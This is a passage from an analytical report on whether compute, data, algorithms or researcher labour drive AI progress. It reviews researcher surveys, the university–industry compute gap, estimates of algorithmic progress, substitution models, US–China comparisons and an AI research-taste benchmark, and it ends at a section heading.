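| US AI researchers | What will drive the next decade of AI progress? | June 2022 | Strong agreement: algorithms 53%, data 44%, compute 40% | Gelles and colleagues |
| People at three AI conferences | How much would unlimited compute speed up progress? | Summer 2018 | 51.2% said it would at least double the rate | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
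| Machine-learning authors worldwide | How much progress would halving each input have cost? | Autumn 2023 | Most for cheaper computing; least for researcher effort and algorithms | Grace and colleagues |
| AAAI community | Will scaling current approaches achieve general intelligence? | Published March 2025 | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely | van der Weij |
| AAAI community | Is a lack of rigour in evaluation impeding research? | Published March 2025 | 75% agreed | AAAI |
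| Lab staff, academics and others | What might limit the automation of AI research? | August–September 2025 | Compute came up in 11 of 25 interviews, data in 5 | Field and colleagues |
| Safety researchers | Can existing paradigms produce general intelligence? | Published 2025 | Average of 3.57 out of 5, probably from seven people | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |
| Forecasters | When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks? (no question on inputs) | April–May 2026 | Median superforecaster: 2028 | Forecasting Research Institute |
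| Policy analysts | No survey; published position | After January 2025 | Compute is a strategic resource and a major bottleneck | IAPS |
| Policy analysts | No survey of analysts; published position | 2023 | Talent is in some ways more important than compute | CSET |

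## Why the communities disagree

Some of the disagreement in these surveys comes from differences in what the questions covered. CSET's respondents rated skill above compute for their own projects but put compute first for the field's progress over the past decade, and both answers can be right. Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents about their most significant project of the past five years and their most compute-intensive one, and for 67% these were the same project. Many who rated skill above compute were therefore describing their most compute-intensive project in years. The 67% may be a little inflated, because respondents with only one or two projects would often have had to name the same one twice.

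Differences in the questions asked can't explain all of the disagreement, because some people also expected different things to happen. Respondents to the NLP Metasurvey disagreed about scaling even though they all judged the same statement, and the lab researchers in Field and colleagues' interviews were more confident than the academics about automating AI research.

### Compute use and worry about compute

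Gelles and colleagues asked people how many GPU-hours their most compute-intensive project had used, and how much they worried that a lack of compute would prevent them from contributing to AI in the next decade. People who had used more compute worried more. They were also more likely to have changed their plans for lack of compute, and to think that compute had driven the field's progress and would continue to. Academia and industry hardly differed overall. Heavy users in academia worried most, but this could be chance, because the differences between sectors were not statistically significant.

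People who have used a lot of compute may be the best judges of its value. Someone who has trained a model on 4 GPUs and then on 64 has seen what the extra compute achieved and doesn't have to guess. That experience would make people value compute more. Academics who had it would worry most about compute, because few universities can easily supply another 64 GPUs.

But the same pattern would appear if people chose work to fit their resources. A researcher with a small cluster picks questions it can answer, then truthfully reports that compute isn't a problem. Another is excited by large models, picks a subject that needs a lot of compute, and worries about getting it. That worry shows what the subject needs, but not whether compute limits AI as a whole. Heavy users at universities would again worry most, because their subject now needs more compute than they have.

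The survey can't separate these explanations, because it recorded each person's compute use and opinions only once. A better test would give randomly chosen researchers extra compute and check whether those who had never wanted it came to think it mattered.

Gelles and colleagues suggest self-selection as an explanation, and there is other evidence that researchers' subjects tend to match their hardware. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that teams made up only of academics had become less common in compute-intensive subjects, especially large general-purpose models, and that academics were increasingly working with open models that companies had already trained. In NLP, Chen and colleagues found the most powerful hardware in papers on agents, code models and language modelling, and generally much less in papers on syntax, sentiment and discourse. The heavy users of compute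 may still be right, since a researcher may have moved into a compute-intensive subject because an early experiment showed that more compute improved results.

Even the heaviest users in CSET's survey used far less compute than frontier labs. The top group started at about 50,000 GPU-hours, or a month on 64 GPUs. OpenAI could use that much in two minutes with the chips Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025.

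### The gap between universities and companies

Concern about unequal access goes back to the early years of deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called it the "compute divide". They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a natural experiment, because few people had expected GPUs to work so well. Deep learning transformed AI conferences but had much less effect on conferences about other subjects, such as mobile computing, so they used the latter to estimate how many AI papers each type of institution would have published if deep learning had not taken off.

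Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Deep learning favoured rich institutions, but compute was only one of their advantages. Large firms also had private data and could pay for talent, including the 180 faculty members they hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap only partly to compute. Their evidence about compute comes from the wording of the papers, which shows that large firms wrote more about deep learning than universities did.

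More recent figures measure the hardware itself.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity | 40% (2019) | 80% (2025) | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | 103,000 (2023) | 1.7 million (2025) | Epoch AI |
| Hardware reported in the median NLP paper, in trillions of operations per second | 91 (2020) | 1,248 (2025) | Chen and colleagues |

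The median hardware available to NLP researchers in 2025 was equivalent to four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, which is about 14 times the 2020 median. But at fivefold growth a year, the training compute of frontier models rose about 3,000-fold over the same period. Chen and colleagues' hardware figures leave out running time, but to keep up, the typical NLP project would have had to run its GPUs over 200 times longer.

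OpenAI's 1.7 million H100s also serve around a billion users, so it would be unfair to compare all of them with a single project. If half went to research and were split equally among 5,000 researchers, each would have about 170, while an academic with four A100s has the equivalent of one or two H100s.

The usual figure of four GPUs per academic is weakly supported. Allen and Taufer take it from a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, who recruited 50 respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels. Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing cluster at three out of five or lower. One said the wait for a GPU could be two or three days, and 41% could not run one job across several machines. Access varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while Swiss universities were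 about to share 10,000 H100s.

Public computing doesn't offset these differences. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023.

The gap can be this large even though CSET found that academics and people in industry used similar numbers of GPU-hours, because a few enormous projects account for much of it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that the median paper on large general-purpose models used four GPUs, with little difference between academia and industry. The mean was 46, and companies dominated among the projects with the most computing power. A typical industry researcher who publishes papers may therefore have about as much hardware as a typical academic, and a survey of typical researchers will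 miss the few who have far more. Published figures also tend to be too low. Of 140 papers whose GPU counts could be compared with what the first author reported, 46% understated the number used.

Unequal access to compute affects beliefs partly by limiting who can test them. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with text. Researchers first credited its success mainly to its training objective, and about three years passed before controlled experiments showed that this overstated the objective's role. Most university groups could not afford such experiments. A shortage of compute could convince one academic that compute is what matters and lead another to a subject that hardly needs it. The gap in resources is well documented, but nobody has measured how often it has each of these effects.

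### Outsiders to academic NLP

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of how language models changed their field. One was Samuel Bowman, the critic of both benchmarks and underclaiming, who had moved from New York University to Anthropic. He said the industry researchers who did much of the early work on scaling had never been close to academic NLP and "were seen as outsiders". The two groups didn't talk to each other much, so they came to different conclusions about what was happening.

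While a professor, Bowman checked the results submitted to a benchmark leaderboard. He noticed that more and more of them came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Many researchers assumed that models would not get much better than BERT without a breakthrough, but he began to think that scale was the main input to progress. Julian Michael, who later led the NLP Metasurvey, also saw that larger models would saturate any benchmark, but he did not find this "inherently interesting". Bowman and Michael seem to have agreed about the facts but differed over what was worth studying, and belonging to separate networks can't explain that difference.

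GPT-3 made the divisions worse in 2020. OpenAI's model was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and outside researchers had to pay to use it and could not see its code. Bowman said people in the field frowned for a while on papers that were mainly about GPT-3. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist who now edits the ACL's reviewing system, considered making another benchmark but decided testing GPT-3 would be "product testing for free". Others thought researchers had to study the most advanced system available, even if a company controlled it. Rogers's side had a fair point, since researchers can't properly explain a model without knowing how its developer built it. But those who avoided GPT-3 for this reason missed some of the best evidence about scaling.

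Several people changed their minds after using GPT-3. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, tried to show his research group that it was a party trick, but after repeated attempts he admitted that it was much more. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on problems from his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could use it to reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years, and described the experience as a career crisis. These stories support the idea that people who use large models know something others don't, at least about what the models can do.

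ChatGPT shocked many others when it came out in November 2022. At EMNLP, a leading NLP conference held about a week later, people asked whether that year's conference would be the last. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that ChatGPT had made entire types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics.

People gave these accounts in 2025, when everybody knew how well scaling had worked, and they may have remembered their earlier views as more far-sighted than they were. Citations are some independent evidence of separate networks. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that academics and industry researchers each tended to cite papers from their own group, and that this preference was stronger in industry. Papers that used a lot of compute also cited academic work less. This could partly reflect subject matter, since people who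 train large models have good reason to cite others who do the same. The networks also overlapped, since two of Quanta's interviewees worked for both a university and Google.

### Benchmarks, software and status

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers, about 70% of them academics, between November 2022 and May 2023. The oldest interviewees remembered a field so small that everyone knew each other. A demonstration impressed people if no machine had done the task before. As the field grew, this informal judgement stopped working and benchmark scores replaced it. Some interviewees missed the old willingness to take risks, but others said benchmarks had helped researchers exchange ideas and abandon elegant methods that worked badly.

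Nearly all the researchers interviewed thought benchmarks were no longer enough. Many complained that a higher score was the only result reviewers would accept without further justification, and one said a typical paper's immediate goal was "to get another 2%". Industry researchers often complained instead that most academic benchmarks were "not real tasks". An academic whose career depends on reviewers has particular reason to see benchmarks as the field's main problem, whereas a company can also judge a system by whether customers use it.

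Shared software also influences what researchers study. Gururaja and colleagues describe a "software lottery", in which a method spreads partly because the available tools make it easy to use. Interviewees said new students could now start producing results in a few weeks instead of six months. The tools help researchers whose ideas fit them and put other ideas at a relative disadvantage. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT. Not all of them used it, but no other paper had come close to that share in any year. Convenient tools may help explain why, as Bowman complained, so many researchers kept studying BERT after better models had appeared.

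The interviewees also disagreed about how difficult scaling was. One said that it was "super simple" once you had the GPUs, while another thought people underestimated the work. Those who considered scaling easy tended to give it little credit as research, while those who found it difficult and surprising gave it more. Few valued scaling highly as a contribution, although many said that others did. The Metasurvey found the same mistake about colleagues' opinions.

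Even people at large technology companies felt short of resources. One said that "modern machine learning expands to fit the available compute", which would help explain why people who use more compute worry more about having enough.

The interviews make it plausible that incentives and tools shape what NLP researchers believe, but Gururaja and colleagues did not interview a comparison group from another field. Most participants worked at Western institutions. All had published at least three papers, so the sample excluded people who left NLP in frustration early on.

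### Whether NLP is still a separate community

Since then, NLP has become harder to distinguish from the rest of machine learning. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 researchers who were established in NLP by 2020 and kept publishing on it afterwards. On average, close to 80% of their papers appeared at the ACL's conferences and related venues until 2020, but this share fell to 63% by 2025. The share at general machine-learning venues, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Some of that increase came from broad AI conferences such as AAAI's, whose share fell.

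Newcomers have moved in the same direction. Jurgens looked at where new researchers published their first three NLP papers as first author. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published mostly at ACL venues and 5% mostly at general machine-learning venues. For those who started in 2024, the figures were 74% and 21%.

Citations may be part of what attracts authors to general machine-learning venues. When Jurgens matched papers with similar content from the same year, those at general machine-learning venues had about 75% more citations. For papers by the same author, the difference was about 118%. Jurgens doesn't claim that the venue caused the difference, and authors may send their best work to the conferences they consider most prestigious.

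The most-cited NLP authors moved away from the ACL least. The ACL's share fell 8.4 percentage points less for the most-cited quarter than for the least-cited quarter. The prominent people who speak for the ACL may therefore be less typical of NLP researchers than they once were, though Jurgens did not study opinions.

The actual change may be somewhat smaller than these figures. Jurgens used a language model to decide which papers were about NLP, and about a fifth of those it selected from general machine-learning venues were about something else. New venues also opened during the period. Established NLP authors still published most of their papers at ACL venues, so the community still exists, but it has become a poorer guide to what language-model researchers think. The papers that introduced GPT-3 and Chinchilla both appeared at NeurIPS. Separate networks therefore explain the disagreements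 of 2020 to 2022 better than those of 2026.

### Who gains from each answer

Companies that sell or rent out chips benefit when customers believe that compute is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Frontier labs that rent their chips need investors to believe that more compute will bring better models, and they benefit if potential competitors decide they could never afford enough. These incentives are another reason to trust the labs' spending more than their statements.

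Academics have interests too, but those interests don't all favour the same answer. If scale solves a problem, years of expertise in older approaches can lose much of their value. Researchers with that expertise therefore have a reason to believe that progress will soon need linguistics, better tests or new ideas. Potts and Callison-Burch had that reason, but using GPT-3 still changed their minds. Other academics want the government to pay for more computing, so they have something to gain by saying that compute is scarce.

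There is little direct evidence about motives. Tal Linzen, who works at both New York University and Google, told Quanta that it was confusing to treat a conversation as scientific when some participants had a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, said that when she showed in late 2023 that the latest GPT models did badly at multiplying three- and four-digit numbers, people reacted emotionally, almost as if she had hurt their baby. Those reactions may reflect pride or enthusiasm more than money.

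The Metasurvey found that academics and industry researchers differ in their views on private firms' influence, and the difference fits their interests. But their jobs may not have caused their opinions, since people who believe in scaling are more likely to join a lab that does it. Bowman says he came to believe in scaling while he was still a professor, and his essay on underclaiming, written before ChatGPT, supports his account. Nobody seems to have tracked the opinions of a large group of researchers before and after they changed jobs, so any estimate of how much interests matter is still a guess.

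## What measurements say about each input's contribution

Researchers can check claims about what limits AI progress against the record of how models improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each model had a published or newly measured result on one of three standard collections of text, which let the researchers compare how well old and new models predicted the same words.

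### Splitting the gains between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text. In their version, a model from year Y counts as having

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)) tokens

where Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are rates of improvement that come from the fit. The results suggest that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, though the plausible range runs from 5 to 14 months.

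At that rate, developers in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than in 2014 to get the same result. Over the same period, the amount of compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, physical compute contributed about 58% of that increase.

Ho and colleagues also divided the fall in prediction error itself among the inputs. Each input's share depends on the order in which the inputs are added, because the value of each depends on the others. They therefore used Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible order. By this method, scaling up accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms for 5–40%.

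"Scaling up" covers both larger models and more text, so the result may not favor the compute view as clearly as it seems to. The table separates the two for three comparisons that end with GPT-3. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that process text one word at a time.

| Starting point | Larger models | More text | Better use of parameters | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | 49% | 32% | 2% | 17% |
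| LSTM (2016) | 64% | 25% | 1% | 9% |
| Transformer (2018) | 57% | 36% | 1% | 6% |

More text accounts for a quarter to a third of the improvement, not counting any gain from models using it better. Ho and colleagues can't tell whether the gain in the last column came from better algorithms or better text. Supporters of the data view could therefore credit data with up to 49% of the improvement between the 2012 network and GPT-3, the same share as larger models, though supporters of the compute view could reply that training on more text takes more compute.

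The estimates have other weaknesses. The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation from the yearly rate, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving that large. Compute also grew while algorithms improved, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. The formula treats all developers as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

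### Innovations that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure. They took a small modern Transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better training text, the total was a factor of less than 100.

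They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, and found most of the missing gains. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves suggests it would need about 77 times less at 2017 compute budgets and 352 times less at 2023 budgets.

The other large gain, a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, came from following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations together gave a 3,360-fold gain, and the two large gains account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large, and better training text might explain the difference.

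If these estimates are roughly right, dividing the credit between compute and algorithms makes limited sense, because each contributed far more when combined with the other. An LSTM trained with a 2023 budget would only have matched a Transformer trained with 1/352 of it, so most of the extra compute would have been wasted without the Transformer. But a developer with a tiny budget would have gained only about eightfold from the Transformer.

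This supports the compute view in one respect. If most of the measured algorithmic progress came from using two ideas at ever larger scale, it would slow as growth in compute slowed, whereas forecasters often assume it would continue even if compute stopped growing. A shortage of compute might also stop researchers from recognizing the next Transformer, because its advantage could look unimpressive in a small experiment.

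Small developers seem to have gained much less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade, compared with the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give. An academic who trains small models and a lab that trains huge ones could therefore both be right while having quite different impressions of how fast algorithms improve.

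The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture new models are compared with. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", which runs only part of the network for each token. A series of such models of growing size would appear to become 63% more efficient every year if compared with LSTMs. But their efficiency advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at a factor of two, so by that measure the yearly rate of improvement would be zero.

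These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM curve extends about five orders of magnitude beyond its last measured point. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and LSTMs might have done better with the same effort.

### How much of the progress was better data

Anson Ho revisited the weaknesses of his own study in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability was falling about tenfold a year (range: twofold to fiftyfold). Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would reduce the compute needed a million-fold, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He concluded that inventions whose benefits depend on scale explain part of the reduction and that much of the rest probably came from better data.

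He credits the best argument for this to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text that other models have written to teach particular skills. Learning from another model can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, so part of the apparent thirtyfold gain from data comes from the compute used to train BERT.

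Ho is not sure that data explains so much of the progress, because some studies tried to exclude models that had learned from other models and still found very rapid progress. Millidge also thought that algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025, as labs adopted new designs and got reinforcement learning to work. He still attributed some of this progress to data, because reinforcement learning works only once a model is good enough to succeed at some of its tasks.

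Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

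Patel and Han describe the gains from better text and a better recipe as mostly independent, because adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap a good deal. Changing both text and recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The better recipe apparently added little once the text was good.

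This is the strongest experimental evidence for the data view, but GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the largest of these models. Small models benefit most from carefully chosen text because they can't absorb much. A large model may do better with more text of lower quality, since strict filtering leaves so little that the model has to train on the same pages many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10 to 1,000 times the compute in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

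Patel and Han also think that their figure of 3.7 understates the gains from the recipes. Many inventions of the period kept very large training runs from breaking down, which saves nothing in a small run. Part of the work on algorithms therefore made more compute usable.

Their result also concerns the quality of text more than its quantity, because most of the newer collections were different selections from the same web crawl. Better selection can make up for a shortage of text for a while, but the gains from sorting the same pages again are limited. The experiment left out synthetic text, expert demonstrations and RL environments, the kinds of data that labs now spend most effort on.

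### Whether researchers can replace compute

Past gains don't show what would happen if one input grew and another didn't. Many forecasters expect AI to supply an enormous amount of research labour while the number of chips grows slowly. Economists often describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The constant r sets how easily one input can replace the other. If r is 1, the inputs are interchangeable. If r is below zero, they are complements, and a shortage of either caps output. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, equals 1/(1 − r).

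Suppose a is 0.5, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1. If r is −1, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If r is 0.5, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The table adds two cases with r between these values.

| r | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
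| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0 (limiting case) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |

The same formula shows which input limits output most. After labour has risen 100-fold, 1% more compute raises output by 0.99% if r is −1 but by only 0.09% if r is 0.5. Even when compute and labour are complements, the ceiling on output can be high. With r at −0.25, output could grow 16-fold before reaching it.

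Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a lab responds by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be good substitutes. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

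Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. Their alternative model assumed that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models, so it counted how many such experiments a lab could run. It gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

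Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, which supports opposite conclusions in the two models. The basic model uses the price of a single calculation, which had fallen sharply relative to wages. In that model, labs were shifting towards the input that had become cheaper, as buyers do when they can substitute one input for another. The alternative model uses the price of a full-sized experiment, which had risen relative to wages because the largest AI models had grown so much. In that model, labs were spending a larger share on the input that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

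The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most labs, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-sized experiments that a lab could run, which is the quantity they meant to study with the alternative model. The estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs would put the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in this ratio would not distort the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

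Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like labs to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and see how much progress each team makes. Since that is expensive, they suggest using AI agents as the labour. An even cheaper option would be for labs to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

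Labour and compute are also becoming harder to distinguish, because AI systems that do research run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab short of chips may therefore also be short of labour.

### A forecast of slower compute growth

If compute is the main limit, AI progress should slow when growth in compute does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how large that slowdown would be. They used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. The measure is the length of the software tasks that agents complete half the time, where length means how long the tasks take a person. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

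Their model assumes that task length depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experimental compute alone. Since task length and compute both grew at steady rates, it follows that

future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in compute)

If compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every 14 months instead of every 7. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80% seven years later than under the old trend, a longer delay because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

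The forecast assumes that researchers' labour never limits progress, so it doesn't test the compute view. It shows how much a slowdown would matter if that assumption were true. Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the forecasting model using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used the same methods at different sizes. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. More compute evidently helps when methods stay the same, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The comparison doesn't test whether better methods come from compute.

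By contrast, Ho wrote in his essay for Epoch AI that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the most likely reason. This isn't a clean test either, because a lab's total compute can grow while its largest training runs stay the same size.

### Chinese developers as a natural experiment

Chinese developers have had far less compute than their US competitors, partly because the US government restricts exports of advanced chips. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US labs had 10 to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

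In January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If compute were all that mattered, the gap should be much larger. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and calculated how much earlier the best US model had reached that score.

Whether seven months is a short lag depends on how fast everything else improves. Suppose US and Chinese compute both grow fivefold a year, and both countries get improvements in algorithms and data at the same time. The lag in years is then the logarithm of the compute gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute.

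| US advantage in compute | Lag with no software progress | Lag if software improves 3-fold a year | Lag if software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 17 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 34 months | 20 months | 14 months |

Compute alone can explain the observed lag if the US has only a tenfold compute advantage and software improves at Ho's fastest central estimate. Under the other assumptions, Chinese developers did better than their compute would predict. Some models did much better. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, a score of 145. Grok 4, which xAI released four months earlier, scored 147 with roughly 120 times as much training compute, though Grok 4's compute figure is speculative.

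This is a poor experiment, and some of its faults make the effect of compute look too small. Chinese developers can train on the answers of US models, so they benefit from compute that US labs paid for. If US labs stopped improving, Chinese progress might slow too. Chinese companies also have talented researchers who may use scarce chips unusually well. The chip shortage may also be smaller than official sales suggest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved over $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

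Other faults in the comparison make compute's contribution look too large. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed Chinese developers' shortage of compute on export controls and a lack of capital. A developer without money can't hire many people or buy much data either, so some of the lag may have nothing to do with chips. Chinese developers who use domestic chips also have to cope with software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and badly documented.

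The leading Chinese and US models also differ in openness. Nearly all the Chinese ones have weights that anyone can download, while the US ones don't. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for open models behind closed ones from January 2026, but that comparison involves largely the same models as the one between China and the US. One therefore can't tell from the figures how much of the gap is due to compute, openness or something else about the companies.

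The size of the gap also depends on the test. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States (The Next Web, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). A US government evaluator judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model also did worse in the evaluator's private tests than its developer's report suggested.

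The disagreement was even sharper over Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Its developer, Moonshot AI, considered it comparable to the best US models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Hacking is only one skill, but measuring how much a compute shortage holds models back requires tests that developers haven't had a chance to practise on.

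### Better experiments in place of more compute

Many things differ at once in comparisons between countries. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) isolated one way labour might replace compute, by choosing better experiments. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting training text or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every trial, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

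They also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding assistant and limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, averaged 0.07.

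The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is direct evidence that better judgement can replace some compute, at least in small projects. One reason is that a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

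The 40-hour limit doesn't count the compute used to run the model itself, so the saving is smaller than it appears. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, chip time for experiments could account for at most $100 of this, so most of the money went on running AI models. The attempt was still far cheaper than an average human attempt, which cost $9,123, but the AI labour that replaced human labour also needs chips.

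The quality of the final results, relative to the experts, also improved more slowly than the multiplier. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Models were reaching the experts' level much sooner, but they were not surpassing it at the same pace. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. If progress at the frontier needs new ideas, or experiments that fill a data centre, better choices on a single chip may save much less.

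### The missing measurement of benchmarks

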